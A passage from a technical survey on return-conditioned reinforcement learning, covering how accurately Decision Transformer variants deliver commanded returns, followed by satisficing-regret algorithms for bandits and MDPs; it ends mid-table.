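Most later methods still command a return but change how the network uses it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls difficulty with stitching the central limitation and covers two variants designed to address it, Q-learning Decision Transformer and Elastic Decision Transformer. Q-learning Decision Transformer brings back dynamic programming, the calculation behind Q-learning. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also uses learned action values to guide a return-conditioned policy. These hybrids can find better behaviour, but like Q-learning, they depend on accurate value estimates.

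Other work simplifies the input. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that only the latest return-to-go is useful, because earlier ones add only past rewards, which reveal nothing about the state beyond what past observations and actions do. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) moves the return out of the token sequence. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows the learner to be a random forest, a collection of decision trees that is easier to inspect than a neural network.

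*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes safety variants that add a second token for the cost still allowed, such as the number of further collisions. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), users typically set the cost to the safety limit and the return to the highest in the log. The design also lets a user set a moderate value for each, as with aspirations for several metrics.

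The basic idea is still used alongside value-based learning. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, presents the two as alternatives for learning from logs and notes that neither can provide evidence about outcomes missing from the data.

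## Testing whether the commanded return is delivered

A return-conditioned network produces actions for any number the user enters, so the builder has to measure the return each command delivers. The basic test is to plot delivered against requested return, which revealed the errors of Dumas's agents. Chen, Lu and colleagues already included such plots in their 2021 paper on Decision Transformer and reported a strong correlation between commanded and earned returns. But correlation is a weak standard, because an agent that always earns half of what the user commands has a perfect correlation and still misses every command except zero.

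### Choosing the commands and the error measure

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) cut off the lowest and highest 5 per cent of logged returns, spaced seven commands evenly over the remaining range, and rescaled that range to run from 0 to 100. The test in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* instead covers the benchmark's whole range in steps of 100 points of raw return, whatever the log contains, so its commands may include returns that the network was never trained on.

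The tests also measure error differently. Tanaka and colleagues want the return of each episode to be close to the command, so they average the absolute differences between the two. The other test takes the root of the mean squared difference between commanded and earned scores, with 30 episodes per command. If an agent earns 10 or −10 with equal chance when the user commands 0, its average return matches the command, but every episode misses by 10. Measuring the error in each episode is therefore better for a builder who needs a particular result from a single episode.

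As in Dumas's tests, both kinds of error need to be compared with a baseline. If the commands are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that ignores them and always earns 50 has an error of about 29 on both measures.

### What the measurements show

Both tests use D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. Each robot has a log from one half-trained policy ("medium"), a log of all the data collected while training that policy ("medium-replay"), and a log that mixes the half-trained policy's episodes with an expert's ("medium-expert").

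*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* compares six models on three robots: Decision Transformer, Tanaka and colleagues' network, Decision ConvFormer, QT, QCS and the paper's own model, Q-Align DT. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution, and QT and QCS push the network towards actions with high learned values.

| Model | Average error over nine logs | Error on the HalfCheetah medium log |
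|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.9 | 28.9 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 28.1 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| Always earning 50, for comparison | about 29 | about 29 |

On the HalfCheetah medium log, the command has almost no effect on most of the models. Decision Transformer scores about 43 there when given a high command, and an agent that earned 43 whatever the command would have an error of about 30. QT and QCS do worse on average than an agent that always earns 50. On one log of a walking robot, QT's error is 64, and an agent that always earned QT's best score of 113 would have an error of about 69. QT and QCS were built to earn high returns, and they do so even when the user asks for less.

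Tanaka and colleagues found smaller errors on varied logs. Averaged over four robots, Decision Transformer missed the commanded return by 13 points on the medium-replay logs and 29 on the medium logs, while their own network missed by 3 and 20. In the Atari game Qbert, Decision Transformer missed by 184 points, nearly twice the width of the range of commanded returns.

On the HalfCheetah medium-replay log, Tanaka and colleagues' network has an error of 1.8 in their own test and 50 in the later one. The difference in command ranges probably explains much of this gap, since the later test also includes commands for returns far above those in the log. A builder should therefore report the range of commands along with any error.

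### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose an agent can take a sure action that returns 5 or a gamble that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the log contains each choice equally often. Every logged episode with a return of 10 was a gamble, so the network always gambles when the user commands 10, and its average return is 0. The same happens when the user commands −10.

| Command | Action | Average return |
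|---|---|---|
| −10 | Gamble | 0 |
| 5 | Sure action | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | 0 |

The network has correctly learned what happened in the log, so more data or a larger network would not help. The log records which action came before a return of 10, but the user needs an action that leads to 10 on average, and there isn't one.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated this with a similar task. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. If the three actions appear equally often in the log, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from that gamble. A network commanded to earn 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) = −0.17. In the experiment, the best average that Decision Transformer reached with any command was −0.02, although always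 taking the sure action would have earned 1.

The loss can be much larger. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between an action that returns 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and an action that always returns 10. A command of 100 selects the first action, which returns 1 on average.

Changing the command doesn't always help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with two actions. The better action returns 1 with probability 0.9, and the worse one does so with probability 0.1. Their version has a general ε in place of 0.1. The better action appears in only 10 per cent of the logged episodes. Among episodes that returned 1, the two actions are equally common, because 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.9 · 0.1. The network therefore chooses at random when the user commands 1, and averages 0.5. The only other return in the log is 0, and commanding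 it delivers about 0.11. No command delivers the 0.9 that the agent could average by always taking the better action. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples from this task for several values of ε and also found no preference between the actions.

### When conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a commanded return is safe from large shortfalls under three conditions.

1. The log contains the commanded return often enough. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the logged episodes earned it.
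2. Chance plays almost no part. For every action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε.
3. The agent subtracts each reward from the command as it goes, so that the command always equals what is still missing.

For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the command by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If nothing after the starting state is random, ε is 0 and so is the shortfall, because a sequence of actions that earned a return once will earn it again from the same start. But even rare chance events can make the bound large. With 20 steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of something unusual at each step, and a return that 5 per cent of the episodes earned, the bound is 0.001 · 22 · 400 = 8.8, almost half of the highest possible total. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that no bound of this form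 can be much tighter.

The theorem bounds only how far the return falls below the target, which is the relevant error for a user who wants a high return. It doesn't rule out an agent earning 5 when commanded to earn 3.

It also assumes unlimited data and a network that fits the logged data perfectly. For a trained network, Brandfonbrener and colleagues add an error term proportional to 1/α and inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples. Halving this term takes 16 times as many examples, and a command that is ten times rarer makes it ten times larger.

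Paster and colleagues ask instead which commands an agent can reliably fulfil in a world with chance events. They prove that a network trained on unlimited data reliably fulfils a command exactly when the probabilities of the next states, given what has happened so far, are the same in the logged episodes that match the command as in the whole log. In the gambling example, a command of 5 meets this condition, but a command of 10 fails it because the gamble won in every episode that earned 10 but only in half of all the episodes in which the agent gambled. Most tasks with chance events have many returns that fail the condition.

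### Commands outside the data

A log often contains many episodes with some returns and hardly any with others. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, removed the highest-return episodes from the logs of two robots and then commanded returns across the whole range. Decision Transformer often missed the commanded return where the remaining data were sparse.

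Brandfonbrener and colleagues designed a task to make the problem worse. They simulated a point that moves on a plane and earns 1 for each step in a goal region but loses 1 for each step in a ring around it. The training data came from a random walk, which usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any episodes had a positive return. None of the return-conditioned networks learned to get a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the networks did well on the same kind of data, because even poor episodes then contained information about which direction was better.

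Common returns can also have gaps between them. In the market where apples come in packs of three, every logged trip ends with zero, three or six apples. A household may want 4.5 apples on average, and a policy can deliver that, but the network has learned about the returns of single trips, none of which is 4.5.

### Commands that barely change the actions

Tanaka and colleagues examined a Decision Transformer trained on logs of a four-legged robot. In the first layer, nearly all the attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next output, went to the states and very little to the return tokens. The robot earned much more than any commanded return, so its return-to-go fell far below zero by the end of each episode, but its behaviour hardly changed.

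Tanaka and colleagues blame the network's design, in which return tokens compete with state and action tokens for a fixed amount of attention. This can't be the whole explanation. The network learns the action probabilities in the log multiplied by P(g | s, a)/P(g | s), and if one action out of a thousand barely affects the total return, this ratio is close to 1 for every action. Even a perfect network would then change its behaviour only slightly at each step. If a single consistent policy produced the log, there are also few alternative actions to choose from. The results fit the idea that the log limits control. Tanaka and colleagues' redesigned network cut the error from 7.2 to 1.8 on the HalfCheetah medium-replay log, but only from 36.9 to 36.3 on the medium log.

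### Training on the agent's own episodes

Agents trained with Srivastava and colleagues' procedure collect their own data, so they could in principle correct bad habits over time. But Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, prove that an episodic version of the procedure doesn't converge to the best policy in a wide class of environments with chance events. The proof assumes no approximation errors and unlimited data, so the failure comes from the training rule itself.

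A small example shows how this can happen. The agent gets four apples 80 per cent of the time at the left stall and 20 per cent of the time at the right stall, and otherwise gets none. The household asks equally often for four apples and for none. In the first round the agent picks stalls at random, so 80 per cent of the trips that brought home four apples went to the left. After training, the agent goes left 80 per cent of the time when asked for four, and 20 per cent of the time when asked for none. Overall it still visits both stalls equally often, so every later log has the same proportions. The agent averages 0.8 · 3.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 2.72 apples when asked for four. It could average 3.2 by always going left, but further training does not raise its average.

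The problem arises because the agent reuses every trip as an example of how to get the return that trip earned. When asked for zero apples, it goes to the right-hand stall and sometimes gets four by luck. It then learns from those trips to go there when asked for four.

### Conditioning on average outcomes

The most direct way to correct for luck is to replace each episode's return label with the average return of similar episodes. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, does this in three steps. First, one network sorts the logged episodes into groups, while a second network learns to predict the next state with the help of the group labels. Training penalizes the first network when its labels make this prediction easier, since such labels reveal luck, and rewards it when they help predict the agent's actions. Second, ESPER calculates the average return of each group. Third, it trains a return-conditioned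 network on these averages instead of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, the groups should be "sure action" and "gamble", with average returns of 5 and 0. A command of 5 then selects the sure action, a command of 0 selects the gamble, and each delivers the commanded return on average. The user can no longer command 10, which is correct because no policy averages 10.

ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 in Paster and colleagues' gambling task. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where the agent wins by making a tile of 128, ESPER won up to 81 per cent of games and Decision Transformer 57 per cent. Training on all five million steps of data instead of 5 per cent of them didn't improve Decision Transformer but brought ESPER's results closer to the commanded returns. Changing the commanded return could set ESPER's win rate anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. In a third task,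 Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects the rightmost column, ESPER won almost every game. The paper gives the return-conditioned network's best average in this task as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The method needs a good model of how states follow one another, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their training settings. Different runs can also group the episodes differently. Yang and colleagues object that two very different groups may have the same average return. A network commanded to earn that average would mix the behaviours of both groups.

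Yang and colleagues' own method, dichotomy of control, replaces the commanded return with a learned code z for what happens later in an episode. Training prevents the code from containing any information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and current action already reveal. A separate value function V(z) learns the average return of the episodes with each code. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's true average return for a code then equals V(z). Given its code, a logged episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and those of its rewards and next states. The network copies the action probabilities from the log, and the restriction on the code makes the other probabilities equal to those of the real environment. The agent therefore produces each episode as often as it occurs in the log for that code, and earns the same average return. The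 proof assumes that the log reflects the real environment, that training leaves no errors, and that the code occurs in the log.

Yang and colleagues then pick the code with the highest V(z). Someone aiming for a target return could instead pick the code whose V(z) is closest to the target, although they didn't test this. In a grid world with slippery ice, their method was no better than Decision Transformer when 30 per cent of the logged actions were random, but clearly better at 50 and 70 per cent. So luck does most harm when the log is poor, because in a good log nearly all episodes, including the lucky ones, come from sensible behaviour.

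Both methods fix only the average. Someone who commands 0 in the gambling example still gets 10 or −10 every time.

### Changing the network or adding a value function

Tanaka and colleagues' fix gives the return tokens their own path through the network. One added component lets every state and action token attend only to returns, and another rescales each token according to the return-to-go at the same step. Across 12 robot logs, the two components together reduced the average error from 19.5 to 10.8, and each helped on its own. The fix adds an attention layer to every block of the transformer. Tanaka and colleagues call the increase in computation slight, while *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* calls it substantial. The network still trains on actual returns, so it learns to gamble as reliably as before, or more so because it follows the command more closely.

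During training, Q-Align DT adds a random amount to the commanded return and uses a learned value function to evaluate the action the network then chooses. It penalizes the network if the command and the action's value move in opposite directions. This rule requires only that a higher command lead to a higher-valued action. A network that earned 1 when commanded to earn 3, and 2 when commanded to earn 6, would satisfy it, so the network still has to learn the actual amounts by imitating the log. Even so, Q-Align DT had the lowest average error in the table above. After training on an ordinary running log, it could also follow target speeds through the commanded return alone, with an average score of −142, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer (closer to zero is better).

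The value function brings back the difficulties of Q-learning. In tasks with rare rewards, it needs extra preparation to be usable. It trains on actions the network chooses when the commands are raised by a fixed offset, so that it learns the value of behaviour better than the log's average. On the HalfCheetah medium log, an offset of zero made the errors larger, mostly for low commands. The paper suggests this is because many different behaviours earn low returns and the value function barely separates them. This is a concern for anyone who wants modest returns from such a model.

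Doctor, a model by Pei and colleagues, checks candidate actions with a value function before acting. It samples many returns close to the command, generates an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the command. Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's value differs from the command by at most the best candidate's distance from the command plus twice the error of the value estimates. More candidates reduce the first term but not the second. The check reduced the average error in the delivered return from 26 to 16 on one robot's log, from 13 to 10 on a second and from 29 to 12 on a third, although results varied by 3 to 8 points between training runs. Each decision took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for Decision Transformer.

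Pei and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers one decision, not the whole episode. In the household's log of 100 trips, walking brought home 5.25 apples on average and the bus 2.5. If the household commands three apples, the agent takes the bus because its value is closer to three, buys one pack if it arrives in time, and averages two apples. Walking and buying one pack would have delivered exactly three. The value of walking was too high only because walkers usually bought two packs.

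In practice, the delivered return can still differ greatly from the commanded one. In a maze task where the agent earns more the closer it stays to a goal, Doctor's sample runs earned 38, 47 and 80 for commands of 10, 40 and 80. Perhaps no route earns as little as 10, but then the agent should have refused the command.

Both models also become maximizers when the command is too high. If every candidate's value is below the command, Doctor takes the highest-valued one, and the theory behind Q-Align DT shows that its choice approaches the highest-valued action as the command grows. This helps on benchmarks, but an agent meant to aim at a target return should not start maximizing because someone mistyped the command.

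### Recalibrating the command

A simpler repair is to correct the number the user enters and leave the network unchanged. The builder measures the average return each command delivers, then looks up the command that delivers the desired average. None of the papers above tests this, but the market example shows how it could work. A command of three delivers 2.25 apples on average, and a command of six delivers 5.5. A household that wants an average of three can command six on 23 per cent of trips and three on the rest, which gives 0.23 · 5.5 + 0.77 · 2.25 ≈ 3.

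Recalibration requires fresh episodes with the agent in control, either in the real task or in a good simulator, and offline learning tries to avoid collecting such episodes. Held-out logged episodes alone aren't enough. They show how well the network predicts other people's actions, but those people, not the agent, produced the returns.

The correction also can't add behavior the agent doesn't have. If the agent earns 43 whatever the command, no correction will make it earn 20. In the gambling example, a user who wants 0 would command 10 after the correction, which gives the right average but the wrong return on every trip. The correction also holds only while the environment stays the same, so if the bus becomes less reliable, the builder has to measure again.

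### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor should start by examining the distribution of returns in the log separately for each kind of starting situation, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues' condition has to hold for each one. A total of six apples may be common in the log as a whole but never occur on trips that start in the rain.

Paster and colleagues' condition gives a way to check for luck using only the log. For each commanded return, the auditor selects the episodes that earned it and compares how often chance events went well in those episodes and in the whole log. In the household's log, the bus arrived in time on two thirds of all bus trips, but on every bus trip that brought home six apples. The builder should therefore expect a command of six to deliver fewer than six apples on average.

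The calibration plot should use episodes the agent itself ran in conditions like those where it will be used, and it should mark which commanded returns the log covers. The auditor should also ask for a separate check that rejects commands with no support in the log.

Finally, the auditor should ask how the builder chose the settings and commands. Emmons and colleagues, for instance, chose the command that performed best in tuning. If the builder tried twenty commands and reports the one whose average return came closest to the target, some of that closeness is due to chance. With 30 episodes and a standard deviation of 10, each command's average has a standard error of 1.8, so a command whose average matches the target exactly can easily have a true mean three points away. The builder should choose the command first and then test it on new episodes.

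## Stopping exploration when an option is good enough

Each time an agent that learns by trial and error tests a new option, it gives up a chance to use one it already knows. If it only needs an option above a given level, it can stop searching once it finds one. Researchers have studied this kind of early stopping mostly in the bandit problem, where the agent's choices don't affect what it can do next.

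### Two ways to count regret

In the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms. Each choice, or pull, gives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. The agent doesn't know the averages at the start. Its regret after T pulls is the total amount by which the chosen arms fell short of the best one:

Regret = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

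Here μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm it chose at pull t, and μ* is the highest average of any arm. Satisficing regret replaces the best arm with a fixed bar S and doesn't charge for arms above it:

Regret_S = Σₜ max{S − μ(aₜ), 0}

Suppose a grocery service buys apples from three suppliers and scores every bag. The suppliers' average scores are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40. The table shows the regret if the service buys 10,000 bags from a single supplier.

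| Supplier's average | Ordinary regret | Satisficing regret, bar at 0.60 | Satisficing regret, bar at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.65 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.40 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 |

If the threshold is 0.60, staying with the second supplier adds no satisficing regret. If it is 0.75, which no supplier reaches, the regret grows with every bag, whichever supplier the service chooses.

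Under satisficing regret, a good pull can't make up for a bad one. If the service buys two bags from the first supplier for every bag from the third, its average score is 0.60, which would meet an aspiration for the expected return. Its satisficing regret still grows by 0.20 with every bag from the third supplier. This makes sense when excellent service one week doesn't help customers who get poor service the next. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the examples of a cloud service operator that may have promised to answer 99 per cent of requests on time and a retailer that may want to have products in stock 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

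*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses ordinary regret instead of this measure, so that it can compare satisficing and optimizing methods on the same scale.

### Why an ordinary learner keeps exploring

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. An arm's margin shrinks when the agent pulls it and grows slowly while the agent pulls others, so the agent returns to every arm from time to time.

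Some of this is unavoidable for an agent that aims for the best arm. Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well on every bandit problem has to pull each inferior arm at least about (2σ²/Δ²) · ln T times in the long run, if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the arm's average is Δ below the best. With σ = 1, this is 22 · ln T for the third supplier, or about 205 bags in the first 10,000 and 51 more each time the number of bags grows tenfold. Each of these bags adds 0.20 to the satisficing regret. UCB1's satisficing regret therefore keeps growing forever, even though two of the three suppliers are good enough.

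Exploring for a while and then committing to one arm doesn't solve the problem. If the service has a 1 per cent chance of committing to the third supplier by mistake, its expected satisficing regret grows by 0.002 per bag, or 2,000 over a million bags.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, changed the way the agent uses its upper bounds. Their agent may pull any arm whose upper bound is at or above the bar. It pulls the arm with the highest bound only if none qualifies. Their guarantee limits the expected pulls of an unsatisfactory arm to

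(8/Δᵢ² + 3) · ln T + 4

where Δᵢ is how far arm i lies below the bar. This still grows with ln T, and they claimed that no algorithm could avoid such growth. They had treated the task as equivalent to finding all the arms above the bar, for which a logarithmic lower bound exists. However, a satisficing agent needs to find only one. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) noticed the conflict when it proved that satisficing regret can stay bounded if the agent knows the bar.

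Reverdy and colleagues also studied agents that only need to be sufficiently confident. Regret then counts only when the agent's belief that the chosen arm is satisfactory is at or below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, fewer than 454 of their algorithm's pulls of the third supplier count, however long it runs. This bound is finite partly because some mistakes do not count. An agent that is 96 per cent sure the third supplier is satisfactory has no regret by this definition, although the apples are just as bad.

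In another version, the agent judges each arm by the probability that a single reward reaches a level M, here called the threshold criterion. If rewards are normally distributed with average m and standard deviation σ, the best arm has the highest (m − M)/σ, so a less variable arm can be better than one with a higher average.

### Making satisficing regret stop growing

*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) corrected the claim about unavoidable growth in regret and gave a simple algorithm, Simple-Sat.

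1. The agent pulls each arm once.
2. If at least one arm's average so far is at or above the bar, it pulls the arm with the highest average.
3. Otherwise, it pulls an arm at random, and then returns to step 2.

If the best arm is above the bar, the satisficing regret after any number of pulls is at most

Σᵢ [Δᵢ + 2/Δᵢ + 2Δᵢ/Δ*²]

The sum runs over the arms below the bar, and Δ* = μ* − S is how far the best arm lies above it.

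The proof uses the fact that an arm's average after n pulls is wrong by ε or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). These probabilities sum to at most 2/ε² over all n. The third supplier is 0.20 below the bar, so its average looks satisfactory for at most 2/0.2² = 50 of its pulls on average. The agent explores at random only when every supplier looks unsatisfactory, including the first, which is the best. The first supplier is 0.10 above the bar, so its average is too low for at most 2/0.1² = 200 of its pulls on average. Random exploration picks the third supplier as often as the first, so it adds at most 200 pulls of the third. Including the initial pull, the agent buys at most 251 bags from the third supplier on average, for a satisficing regret of 50.2.

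The constant bound is not always an improvement in practice, because the minimum number of pulls that Lai and Robbins proved for ordinary algorithms passes 251 only after about 80,000 bags. The bound also gets much worse when the bar is close to the best arm. With a bar of 0.69 it is about 6,657, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 bags, since even buying every bag from the third supplier loses only 2,900.

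Simple-Sat also needs a target that at least one arm can meet. If none can, the agent soon detects this and then pulls arms at random forever. Michel and colleagues' second algorithm, Sat-UCB, works whether or not the target is reachable.

1. If some arm's average is at or above the bar, the agent pulls one of those arms.
2. If none is, but some arm's upper confidence bound is at or above the bar, it pulls one of those arms at random.
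3. If even the upper bounds are all below the bar, it follows UCB1.

When the bar is reachable, the satisficing regret is still bounded by a constant, with a 7 in place of the last 2 in the formula. In the example, the bound is 150.2. When the bar is out of reach, ordinary regret grows with ln T, as it does for UCB1.

Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 arms whose average rewards ran from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. With a target of 0.80, Sat-UCB soon settled on a satisfactory arm, while the satisficing regret of the standard algorithms kept growing. With an unreachable target of 1, Sat-UCB did somewhat worse than UCB1 at first because it explores at random, but it caught up later. A variant that skips the second step did best in the experiments with a reachable target, but nobody has proved that its satisficing regret stays constant.

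Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had reached a related result in 2019 with a risk-sensitive value function. It multiplies the difference between an arm's average and the bar by the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest result. This favours well-tested arms among those that look satisfactory, or the least-tested arms if none do. According to Michel and colleagues, the rule always ends up at a satisfactory arm, and its regret is finite if the bar lies between the best and the second-best arm. With a bar of 0.68, for example, only the first supplier is good enough, so satisficing and finding the best arm are the same task.

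### Many arms, and a bar that may be out of reach

These algorithms test arms one by one, which becomes impractical when there are many. A shop that can charge any price has infinitely many arms, and some have expected returns just below the target. A price whose expected return falls short by 0.001 adds 2/0.001 = 2,000 to Michel and colleagues' bound, and prices with smaller shortfalls add even more.

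Feng and colleagues avoid this with SELECT, which uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to find candidates. It works in rounds.

1. The agent runs the ordinary algorithm for a number of pulls and then picks one of those pulls at random. The arm it pulled there becomes the candidate. Good algorithms spend most of their pulls on good arms, so the candidate is probably good.
2. It pulls the candidate a fixed number of times to get a reliable average.
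3. It keeps pulling the candidate as long as its lower confidence bound, the average minus a margin, is at or above the bar. When the bound falls below, it starts a new, longer round.

The lower bound makes the test strict. An unsatisfactory arm stays in the test for only about one more pull on average, even if it is just below the bar. Satisfactory arms can also fail in early rounds, because the margin after n pulls is √(4 · ln n / n), which is large when n is small. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows roughly with √T, round i has 4ⁱ pulls in each of its first two steps. In the supplier example, the best supplier is 0.10 above the bar. The margin is 0.16 after the 1,024 pulls of round 5 and 0.09 after the 4,096 pulls of round 6, so this supplier will usually fail the test before round 6. By the time it passes, the service has bought almost 11,000 bags. Satisficing regret grows slowly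 during this time because the ordinary algorithm is already choosing mostly good suppliers.

If the bar is reachable, the expected satisficing regret is bounded by a constant that depends on Δ* but not on how close the arms below the bar are to it. With K arms, the bound is roughly K/Δ* apart from logarithmic factors, and Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Halving the distance between the bar and the best arm therefore roughly doubles the bound. If the bar is out of reach, SELECT's ordinary regret grows about as fast as that of the algorithm it uses in step 1, so the agent doesn't have to know in advance whether the bar is reachable.

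Average satisficing regret can stay constant even when rare runs have very high regret, and Feng and colleagues show that this happens with SELECT. Their modified version, SELECT-LITE, makes such runs much less likely and still has a constant average. For ordinary regret, by contrast, any algorithm that makes very bad runs sufficiently rare has an average regret that grows much faster than ln T. In a test with prices based on real avocado sales, SELECT's satisficing regret stayed constant, and SELECT did better than the other algorithms whether or not the bar was reachable.

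Recent work adapts these ideas to harder settings. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) uses similar rounds for an agent with limited resources. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) studies a wireless transmitter that must choose a combination of beams and data rates. Its algorithm starts with a phase that uses lower confidence bounds. As long as these bounds are correct, it never chooses an unsatisfactory combination in that phase.

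Arms that change over time are a more basic difficulty. Suppose the service has bought 10,000 bags from the second supplier, whose average then drops from 0.65 to 0.50. The overall average stays above the bar of 0.60 for another 5,000 bags, so the service keeps buying from that supplier, which adds 500 to the satisficing regret. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that an agent that knew when the arms changed could restart its algorithm each time, and its regret would grow only with the number of changes. An agent that doesn't know has to detect the changes from its own rewards, and while it stays with one supplier, it learns nothing about the others.

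### Deciding how much to learn

The constant bounds concern very long runs. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) discounts rewards by a factor γ per pull, so it matters how quickly the agent finds a good arm. Its main example has K arms with fixed rewards, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, so one pull reveals an arm's exact value. With a million arms, finding the best one takes about half a million pulls on average, while finding one worth at least 0.9 takes about ten.

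Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, does badly in this case. It draws a possible set of arm values from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the best arm in that draw. With very many arms, some untested arm nearly always comes out best, so the agent almost never pulls the same arm twice. Satisficing Thompson sampling instead pulls the first arm that is good enough in the draw. In this case, the agent tries arms in order until it finds one worth at least 1 − ε, then keeps pulling it.

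The cost is easy to estimate. The search takes about 1/ε pulls that lose about ½ each, and the chosen arm then loses ε/2 on average at every later pull. With discounting, the total regret is at most about

1/(2ε) + ε/[2(1 − γ)]

This is lowest at ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ). Thompson sampling has a regret of 1/[2(1 − γ)] when the number of arms is unlimited. With γ = 0.99, the two values are 10 and 50, and with γ = 0.9999 they are 100 and 5,000. The best ε therefore depends on how long the agent will benefit from what it learns, and an agent with more time should search for a better arm.

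Russo and Van Roy define satisficing regret differently. Their bar lies a fixed distance D below the best arm's reward, so the agent has to know D, whereas a bar of 0.60 requires no knowledge of the best arm. Rewards above their bar count as negative regret, so good pulls can offset bad ones.

They explain the saving by counting the information that the agent needs. Identifying the best of K equally promising arms takes log₂ K bits, or about 20 bits for a million arms. The first arm within ε of the best takes

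−[ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)] / ε

bits, even when the number of arms is unlimited. Their general bound on regret grows with this amount of information and with the cost of obtaining each bit. A designer can therefore compare possible targets by how much they lose and how much the agent has to learn.

| ε | Bits needed | Average loss per pull | Bits + 10 · loss | Bits + 50 · loss | Bits + 100 · loss |
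|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 | 0.005 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

The last three columns assign a weight to loss. At a weight of 10, the agent should accept any arm in the top half. At 50 it should look for an arm in the top tenth, and at 100 for one in the top hundredth. Finding the smallest number of bits for a given loss is a problem from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compressing data when some error is acceptable. With the BLASTS algorithm, which Arumugam and Van Roy proposed in 2021, the agent makes this trade-off itself by recalculating its learning target as its beliefs change. The designer sets the weight on loss instead of ε.

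This account depends on reasonable starting beliefs. If the agent believes that arm values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only one arm in a million is actually worth more than 0.9, it will expect to find a good arm after ten pulls and will search for a very long time.

### When actions change the state

In a full MDP, each option is a whole policy. Testing every policy as a separate arm is impractical, since even 20 states and four actions give about a trillion deterministic policies. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner) shows that an agent can learn the rewards and transition probabilities instead. The paper studies tasks with no fixed end, where a policy is satisfactory if its long-run average reward per step reaches the target.

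Their algorithm, SAT-RL, first tries every action in every state a few times. It then repeats the following steps.

1. The agent builds a model from all its observations and calculates the policy with the highest average reward in that model.
2. If that average is at or above the bar, the agent follows the policy until it has visited every state to which the policy keeps returning.
3. Otherwise, it collects more samples of every action in every state.

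If some policy is above the bar, the expected satisficing regret is bounded by a constant, but that constant can be very large. One of its terms is A · S² · D^3.5/Δ*², where A is the number of actions, S here is the number of states, D is the diameter (the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart), and Δ* is how far the best policy is above the bar. With four actions, ten states, a diameter of ten and a Δ* of 0.1, this term is about 126 million before logarithmic factors. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that parts of the bound are too pessimistic. The lower bound they prove is far smaller, on the order of A · S divided by the smallest gap between the bar and a policy below it.

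A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, explores with UCRL2, a standard method for maximizing reward in an unknown MDP. Its regret depends on how high the target is.

| Position of the bar | Satisficing regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
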